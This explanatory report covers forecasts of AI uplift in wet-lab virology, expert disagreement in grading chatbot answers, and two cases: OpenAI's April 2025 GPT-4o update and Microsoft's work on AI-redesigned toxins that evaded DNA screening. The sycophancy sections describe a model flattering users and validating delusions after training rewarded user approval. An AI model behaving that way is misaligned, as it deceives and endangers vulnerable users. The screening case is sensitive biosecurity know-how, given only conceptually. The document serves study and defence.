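Five people in the internet group and four in the group with models completed all three tasks. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the outcome. "Superforecasters" are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

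| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups.

Much of the virologists' error came from overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual share. Their two median forecasts imply that AI models would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply that models would double it. Too few people finished for the trial to measure this multiplier well directly, so Hong and colleagues combined evidence from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated a multiplier of 1.32 for the core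 tasks, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. On this rough comparison, the virologists forecast the effect of AI at least as well as the superforecasters did, but were much less accurate about how often novices would succeed without it.

A moderate error in estimating success at each task becomes a large one when a person has to succeed at all three. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, an overall success rate of 30% would require a 67% chance of success at each (0.67³ ≈ 0.30), while the actual rate of 6.6% would require about 40%.

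Specialists did not overrate beginners at every task. The trial's planners expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it by working beside someone experienced, but 55% of the internet group managed it. Beginners struggled far more with assembling DNA and producing the virus. The planners chose the number of participants by assuming overall success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Their poor forecast made the experiment less informative, because at the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

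### Why the two errors run in opposite directions

Specialists underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. These results are compatible because the test measured only the model's answers, while success in the trial also depended on what beginners could do with them.

In the test, an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and attached the relevant picture. A beginner in a laboratory has to do all of this, then decide whether the answer makes sense and follow it by hand. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show the hand movements that a written answer has to describe.

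Specialists could be making both errors because they judge difficulty by their own experience. Knowledge that took them years to acquire would seem out of a model's reach, while steps they now perform without thinking would seem easy for a beginner. Neither forecasting study tested this explanation.

A hazard team should therefore ask separately what a model can answer and what a particular kind of person could do with its help. Machine-learning researchers who follow the pace of progress may be better judges of the first. Someone who teaches beginners in a laboratory may judge the second better than a senior virologist who has not watched a student's first attempt in years.

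### How much the group differences mean

The ranking of the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues report p-values, which give the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were really alike. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| Comparison | Forecast with internet only | Forecast with models |
|---|---|---|
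| Virologists and everyone else | 0.179 | 0.065 |
| Superforecasters and all specialists | 0.727 | 0.239 |

None of the four meets the standard. The researchers also drew many random samples from their forecasters, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of them, which is limited support for the ranking.

The absence of virologists from the top 15 forecasters counts more heavily against them. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the best 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If virologists had been as likely as anyone else to make the list, the chance of all 17 missing it would have been less than 2%. However, the researchers chose the cut-off of 15 after trying others.

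The trial's results are also uncertain. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change them noticeably. A standard 95% interval runs from about 3% to 15% for the internet group and from about 2% to 13% for the group with models. The superforecasters' 8% is inside the first interval, and their 16% is just above the second. The virologists' 30% and 40% are far above both, so bad luck in the trial is unlikely to explain their error.

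The forecasters changed their views of the danger only a little. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### What later uplift studies show

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much more positive result for tasks done entirely on a computer. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling their odds of a correct answer. On one DNA design task, the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. The exception was a set of long virology questions, on which novices with models scored slightly lower than those without (0.534 against 0.582), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

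Models may help less with thinking, and poor manual skill may prevent less of the harm, than this result and the laboratory trial together might suggest. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the trial's records in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that wrong choices of DNA pieces or method could explain many of the failures. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right DNA pieces. Only 12 made the correct products, which seemed to show that most lacked manual skill. But many had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and according to their laboratory notebooks, only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked.

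The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), compared with 12 out of 56 (21%) overall. Choosing the pieces requires no manual skill, and the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

If so, the reassuring result of the 2025 trial may already be out of date. After the forecasters learned that result, their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They may have underestimated AI progress again, because they had just seen a model do worse than they expected. A repeat of the trial would settle the question. Anthropic has also judged that Claude Fable 5.1 has reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which is another reason not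 to rely on the older result.

Some specialists think people overestimated the difficulty of laboratory work as a barrier to misuse from the start. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. That experience deserves attention, but the virologists who overestimated beginners in the trial relied on similar experience.

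Amazon's study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), covers a wider range of weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues recruited people with limited scientific training to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some using a model and others a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. Graders sometimes considered the model's instructions as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological weapons.

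The laboratory trial could use machines to count living cells and read DNA, while Amazon's result depends on human graders. Random disagreement among graders makes a real improvement harder to detect, and if they disagree because they have different ideas of what makes a plan work, the result may depend on who was on the panel.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Three psychiatrists disagreed in this second way in a study by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. The study collected 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide. Each then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the likelihood of harm, empathy, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer explained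 the limits of an AI system.

The researchers measured inter-rater reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. The values ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Raters disagreed slightly more about answers that might encourage suicide than about answers on attention-deficit disorder, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

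One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, and explained in an interview that an answer earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both rules are defensible, and more practice with the scoring guide would not have shown which was correct.

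Reliability can also be low because the answers are alike. If almost every answer leaves out the reminder, a careful psychiatrist who looks for it will still give almost every answer the same mark. The study was also limited by having only three raters, all trained in the United States, who saw single answers rather than conversations. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every quality but later treat high harm scores as signs of greater harm, so it is unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist thought the answers more or less dangerous than the others did.

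A company could reduce the effect of individual raters by averaging more of them. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k similar raters has reliability:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Across all eight qualities, r was 0.269, which gives the average of three psychiatrists' ratings a reliability of 0.53. A company would need nine psychiatrists to pass 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent, and 32 for boundaries alone. Even then, the average would hide that some psychiatrists want an explicit reminder and others don't. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking raters to describe their approach before they start, and examining an answer more closely when they strongly disagree.

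Disagreement among experts is less of a problem when they are looking for hazards than when they are grading answers. If one psychiatrist can explain how an answer might hurt somebody, the hazard belongs on the list, even if two colleagues would have let the answer pass. But a company that consults only one psychiatrist may miss the hazard by choosing one who would have let the answer pass.

### Why 75% agreement can mean little

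OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians from the company's physician network agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers in the project, and OpenAI described the reviewers' reliability as fair.

Raw agreement includes agreement by luck. Suppose two clinicians each find 70% of answers acceptable but choose which ones at random. Both will accept an answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both will reject it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They will therefore agree 58% of the time without any shared judgement at all. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of reliability, removes this effect:

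κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 75% observed agreement and 58% expected by chance, kappa is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40. This means the clinicians' agreement exceeded chance by only about 40% of the maximum possible amount.

| Share of answers each clinician accepts | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 75% | Kappa at 77% |
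|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

OpenAI did not give the share of answers that its clinicians found acceptable, so readers can't tell which row applies. If the middle row applies, its clinicians would be somewhat above the three psychiatrists, but much closer to them than comparing 75% with 0.295 suggests.

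The tasks also differed. OpenAI's clinicians gave a yes-or-no verdict, so two people who would rate an answer 4 and 5 on a longer scale can both say yes. The psychiatrists had to distinguish eight qualities, which leaves more room for disagreement. A developer that reports agreement between specialists should therefore publish both the share of answers they accepted and a measure of agreement corrected for chance. It should also report the most serious cases separately, because the psychiatrists disagreed most on those.

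### What specialists can judge when a model outscores them

Comparing models with specialists on written tests used to offer some reassurance, because a model that scored worse than virologists probably couldn't replace one. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that models now beat experts on most such tests, so the tests alone can no longer rule out danger.

The answer keys become less reliable too. Each answer in the virology test is what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio found that models consistently gave some answers that differed from the key, and acknowledged that progress is hard to measure where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses marks. OpenAI had expected testers to need more knowledge as models improved, but a virologist can't outperform a model trained on the field's literature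 just by studying more.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A virologist who cannot explain why a culture died can still try a model's suggestion and see whether the next culture survives. But nobody should grow a dangerous virus to test a model's instructions, so in the most serious cases biosecurity specialists have to rely on safer substitutes, such as the harmless virus in the trial.

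Specialists can also test models on the parts of their work that written questions leave out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks that require models to interpret raw experimental data. The company introduced them because tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Practising scientists know what ordinary failures look like, so they can write such tests even after models outperform them on tidier tests.

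Trials with people provide better evidence but take a long time. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. METR suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests. Trials of whether AI helps experts design something new would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and there may be no established procedure to measure success against. These trials would still need virologists to design the tasks and sometimes to take part.

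### Whether an AI model can fill a missing seat

A company without a virologist might consider giving the seat on its hazard team to a model that beats 94% of virologists on a test. The best argument for doing so is that the model might help identify hazards that span fields. It has learned from texts on virology, network security and psychiatry, so it might connect facts from each without specialists having to meet. A company could also let the model read secret findings from every team, though this would make the system an attractive target for thieves.

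The experiments described here offer only indirect support. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with help from models often came close to the accuracy of human experts or exceeded it. But the questions were already written and had known answers. A hazard team has to work out what to ask, and it has no answer key for checking whether its list is complete.

In the laboratory trial, participants who received bad advice about DNA often followed it because they lacked the knowledge to recognise the mistake. A team that uses a model because it has no virologist may similarly accept a fluent list of biological hazards that are actually harmless, or waste weeks on a hazard that is impossible. A virologist could use the same model much more safely, although a team with a virologist needs the model less.

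Even an accurate model may miss the same hazards as the specialists. Suppose a virologist and a model each find 80 of 100 biological hazards. If their omissions are unrelated, the model will find 16 of the 20 hazards the virologist missed. If the model learned mostly from what virologists have written, it might find only five of those 20, even though it still finds 80% of the hazards overall.

SecureBio suggests that models did well on the test because they were good at identifying expert consensus. That makes this overlap a serious concern, since a hazard search most needs help where the consensus is wrong or missing. Asking the same model five times would add little, just as copies of the best solver add nothing in the Hong-Page theorem. A second company's model might help more, but it was probably trained on many of the same books and papers.

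A model used to examine another model may share its faults. If both were trained to give agreeable answers, the examiner could misclassify flattery as kindness. Using another developer's model reduces this risk, though different developers may have trained for similar qualities. Some hazards depend on facts that nobody has written down. At the New Jersey acetylene plant, for example, a model would not have had information about the open drain unless somebody supplied it.

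If a company uses a model, people should still write their own lists first. The model can then suggest additions and combinations across fields, and an outside specialist can check a sample of its entries for a few hours' pay. The company can also test the model on boundary hazards that staff found and fixed but never published, since published ones may have been in its training data. The useful measure is how many hazards the model finds that the human team missed. If nobody on the team can judge the entries in some field, the company should hire or contract a specialist in that field next.

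## Case reports: a hazard missed in ChatGPT and one found in DNA screening

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of its release because it flattered people and encouraged their doubts and anger. Some of the company's own testers had felt uneasy about the update before it was released. Eighteen months earlier, two Microsoft researchers had found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers would not recognise them. They gathered a team that repaired the suppliers' screening software before the public heard of the problem. In both cases, people in different fields understood different parts of the hazard.

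Much of the record comes from the organisations involved. OpenAI wrote its own account of what went wrong, and the Microsoft team reported its own success. The ChatGPT case has also been examined by outsiders. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), written for the *New York Times*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

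### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring answers the model writes and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data.

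Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (seeking approval through flattery and agreement).

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a hopeless business plan, and the model can either answer honestly or flatter the user.

| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Total if feedback counts for 30% | Total if feedback counts for 50% |
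|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

With these figures, flattery scores higher once user feedback makes up more than about 43% of the total score. Staff who raised the weight of user feedback from 30% to 50% would see users' ratings improve, but would notice the flattery only if they measured it separately.

### What each group knew before the launch

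OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users receive a new version and analysts compare their behaviour with that of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back every day when they had it.

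The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, that some testers worried more about tone and style, and that others felt the behaviour was slightly off. The two accounts could both be true if people discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a test result. But OpenAI's account implies that the testers couldn't name the problem, whereas the employees' account implies that they named it and were overruled.

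Other staff knew things that would have made the testers' unease more alarming.

| Group | What it knew | What kept that knowledge out of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training staff | The update gave more weight to users' approval | Each change had passed its own tests |
| Analysts of user tests | People liked HH and returned to it | They had no measure of flattery or harm |
| Model Behavior team | HH agreed with people too readily | It had an impression to offer, and the other side had figures |
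| Researchers on emotional reliance | The heaviest users had the worst outcomes | Their work was not part of the release process |
| Senior managers | Strange emails had arrived from enthralled users | They had only begun to look into them |

The researchers' evidence came from a joint project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in autumn 2024. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use it more, so the study does not prove that heavy use causes harm. The finding was still a good reason for the product team to stop treating daily return as a plain sign of success.

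In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. OpenAI already had a team that searched real conversations for abuse, but it looked for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and did not yet look for signs of mental distress.

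This resembles what Turner found in his disaster inquiries, where each party had slightly different information and no obvious reason to compare it. The good A/B test results made comparison seem even less necessary.

Averages from such a test can hide serious harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a hypothetical test with 10,000 users, about seven would be in that group. If all seven became ill and stopped using ChatGPT, the share of users who returned would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. They might instead return more often and click thumbs-up on every flattering answer, which would improve the test results despite the harm to them.

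### Whether OpenAI lacked expertise or authority

OpenAI says its managers ultimately had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of the subjective impressions of some expert testers. They launched it, and the company has since called that the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on the account the same day, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the judgment of people who had tried the model.

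That reading fits the problem of tone. OpenAI employed people who could recognise sycophancy, and they did so, or came close, before the launch, but they had no power to stop a release. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It used its tests for deception and false statements more to follow progress than to block a release. A tester who found the model fawning could only try to persuade the managers, because there was no recognised way to stop the launch as there would have been if the model had helped a poisoner.

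OpenAI describes its vibe checkers as experienced model designers, and its account of the review mentions no clinician. A designer can notice that a chatbot is gushing, but a psychiatrist is more likely to think of the user who has stopped taking medication and wants to be told that this was brave. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable to constant validation, and that studies suggest they could make up 5% to 15% of the population. Managers with that information would have been weighing a possible danger to millions of people, which is harder to dismiss than an awkward tone.

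The general hazard was also already known. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how an earlier model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Krueger says that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

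So OpenAI needed a clinician in the review as well as a way for reviewers to stop a launch, and either one alone might have failed. The detection model from the theory section can include this if a stands for the probability that managers act on a warning:

P(hazard stopped) = p_A × p_B × c × a

The best team in that section found 81% of boundary hazards, but if managers act on only three warnings in ten, the company stops just 24% of all boundary hazards. With the weakest team, it would stop 19% if managers always acted. Most of the benefit of better specialists and better communication is therefore lost when a, the share of warnings managers act on, is low. OpenAI could easily have raised a by giving the testers a way to quantify the problem. For example, they might have written 100 messages from imaginary users with dangerous plans and counted how often HH and the existing version approved.

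### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses and praising absurd ideas. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected more worrying examples. In one, a user wrote about having stopped medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

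By Sunday, OpenAI's staff agreed that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. HH was therefore in use for about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

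The version that OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, though less so than the one that had caused the public outcry. Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot annoying in this way. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Such cases can't establish that ChatGPT caused a crisis, or how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. HH, the version launched in April, was available for only five days and can't account for crises that began before or after them. The hazard also includes the longer period when hundreds of millions of people used a version whose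 problems were less obvious.

### Clinicians join the work

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process and let volunteers try some updates early.

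The promise about testers' impressions matters most, because it changes the term a in the formula. It also departs from the Preparedness Framework, which tracks a risk only if somebody can measure it. The promise is hard for outsiders to check, because a blocked launch usually leaves no public trace. In a July brief, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its remedies and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the April update.

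In August OpenAI made GPT-5, which flattered users less, the default model. In October it described the work of its Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them had helped in recent months by writing ideal answers to difficult messages, analysing ChatGPT's replies, rating replies for safety, or advising on the general approach.

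Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, and OpenAI used automated tests to compare the update with the August version of GPT-5.

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated score for August's GPT-5 | Automated score for the October update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% | 92% |
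| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated scores look much more impressive, but they measure how closely the model follows OpenAI's own written guides, and they use a different model as the baseline. By the clinicians' figures, the new model gave about 61 undesired answers about psychosis or mania for every 100 from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so ordinary ones would produce far fewer undesired answers. The clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the answers, which makes small improvements hard to confirm.

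Outside specialists also saw progress. Stanford psychiatrists and the children's charity Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says its later models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. The MIT laboratory also found a significant improvement, except when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

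None of the clinicians' four tasks includes deciding whether to release a model. Their influence depends on another change OpenAI made in October, when it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. This brought research that had been outside the release process in April into it, but the announcement did not give a score that would stop a launch.

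### What has happened since

The commercial pressure that had favoured HH soon returned. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

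That month, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers whose role is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. At about the same time, Altman, the chief executive, announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would ask the new council how this might affect users' well-being. This was a new test of how much weight specialists' advice carried, because Altman had already made the plan public.

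Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that all eight of OpenAI's wellbeing advisors warned against adult mode. They thought it could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use it. OpenAI kept developing it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the company's age check was misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could let in as many as 12 million of them.

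OpenAI then postponed the launch indefinitely but said the feature was still coming. The council may have contributed to the delay, but the failing age check would have been a strong reason by itself. Unlike the testers in April, these specialists could name the hazard and all agreed on it, but they still had no formal power to stop the work.

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Later that month, 42 states demanded records on several subjects, including sycophancy and how OpenAI keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety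 practices* reports that the company also cited safeguards for minors and people in distress, a system that estimates users' ages, and tools for parents.

Eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, connects the suits with Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety on social media. The claims against OpenAI are only allegations, and the states have an interest in making the facts look as damning as possible. But courts and investigators can demand internal messages, and if they obtain the Slack discussion of HH, the public may learn whether the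 testers named sycophancy before the launch.

### A gap in DNA screening

Laboratories that want to study a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a commercial supplier. To keep dangerous material from the wrong people, suppliers check who the customer is and use software to compare each order with known toxins and pathogens. The software has traditionally checked for similarity to natural sequences.

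AI tools can now rewrite a protein's sequence while preserving its shape and perhaps its effect. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence. Protein designers knew that the tools could do this and valued them for developing medicines, while screening specialists knew that their software relied on sequence resemblance. These facts become alarming only when someone considers them together, which makes this a boundary hazard.

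Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who trained in both medicine and computing, recognized the possible hazard in 2023 while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist who works on AI and protein engineering, whether freely available tools could disguise a known toxin so that the screening software would miss it. In *The Paraphrase Project*, on his website, Horvitz dates their first internal report to 27 October 2023.

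The two men sent thousands of redesigned sequences to DNA suppliers, and nearly all the sequences passed screening. Microsoft names two suppliers at this stage, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whereas *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports four. The work was done entirely on computers and nobody made the proteins, so it is not known how many would have been toxic.

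Jake Beal works at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. When he ran 10,000 of the altered sequences through his own program, it caught almost none of them, and he recalls that his heart froze. This result was much harder to dispute than a tester's feeling that a chatbot is slightly off.

### Patching first and publishing later

At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised Horvitz not to distribute the report. Another government specialist called the discovery the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a term from computer security for a weakness that defenders don't yet know about. Prompted by the comparison, Horvitz asked the head of Microsoft's security division how best to handle such weaknesses.

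The result was a process modelled on a computer emergency response team, or CERT. A small group who can repair a weakness learn of it first and work in confidence. Once a repair exists, they tell everyone else who runs the affected software, and then they publish. Beal suggested that anyone who already had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well join the group. This is one way to deal with the problems that secrecy causes for mixed teams.

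The twelve contributors came from Microsoft, Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies, RTX BBN, Battelle, Aclid, the University of Birmingham and IBBIS, an international nonprofit for biosecurity and biosafety. Several had worked in more than one field. James Diggans of Twist had studied both computer science and microbiology, and Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS was an engineer by training who had automated biology laboratories. Diggans also chaired the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of more than 40 companies and organisations, so the team had direct access to the companies that would need the repair.

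Wittmann says in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening programs had a first patch within one or two weeks. But a patch that recognises one disguised toxin may fail on others, so the team extended the test to 72 proteins, including 10 from viruses. The team told the consortium about the weakness and the repair in about July 2024. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that producing and distributing the patch took ten months, a figure that must refer to this broader version.

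According to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint, the patched programs detected an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. The patch can protect only orders sent to suppliers that install it.

Publishing the findings took far longer than patching, because the team spent between a year and a half and two years working out what to reveal. Some experts opposed ever sharing such findings, while others said people needed them to build defences. The journal *Science* rejected a first version because it was too vague for others to reproduce. Eventually the team and the journal agreed that IBBIS would hold the sensitive data and computer code, sort them by level of danger, and decide who could see them. IBBIS gives its reasons to anyone it turns away, and they can reply. The team published the results on 2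 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).

The repair has held up fairly well. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four patched programs a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. The paper also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that current design tools may not be able to disguise a protein enough to escape patched software while keeping it working. Much the same team found the weakness, repaired it and tested the repair, so an independent test would be useful.

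Nobody on the team considers the problem solved. Wittmann and colleagues expect screening sequences for resemblance to known hazards to become less effective as design tools improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does, but none is ready for use. An outside expert also told the Science Media Centre that predicting future dangerous proteins is a significant challenge. Diggans would like somebody to repeat the exercise every six months.

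### The two cases compared

| | GPT-4o update | Paraphrase Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Testers of ChatGPT's tone, then users | A senior scientist and a protein engineer |
| Who convened the others | Nobody until after the launch, when the ChatGPT teams met in a "war room" | Horvitz |
| Who could act | Managers who controlled the launch | Makers of screening software and DNA suppliers |
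| First remedy | Three days after the release began | One or two weeks after the discovery |
| Broader remedy | About four months to GPT-5, six to the clinicians' results | About nine or ten months |
| Public account | Within about a week | After 14 months as a preprint, and two years in *Science* |

OpenAI's case went worse because of the order of events, even though OpenAI acted faster at almost every stage. HH reached the public before anyone brought the relevant people together, whereas the Microsoft team assembled them before disclosing the weakness publicly. The DNA suppliers' customers were still at risk until the patch, because the design tools were already public and anyone who had the same idea could have tried it. The team knows of no attack, which may be partly luck.

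Rank also mattered. Horvitz could reach the chief executive of Twist, a DNA company, who quickly put him in touch with Diggans. The Model Behavior team had to convince managers who could see favourable figures. A junior screening analyst with Horvitz's idea might have had as much trouble as the testers did.

The companies also had different incentives to heed specialists' warnings. A DNA supplier gains little from selling a disguised toxin, and its competitors share its interest in preventing a scandal. Diggans describes the consortium as a place where fierce rivals cooperate on screening. OpenAI, by contrast, would have had to give up a version of ChatGPT that people preferred and used more often. Specialists may therefore need the most formal authority when the same product feature creates both a hazard and a commercial advantage.

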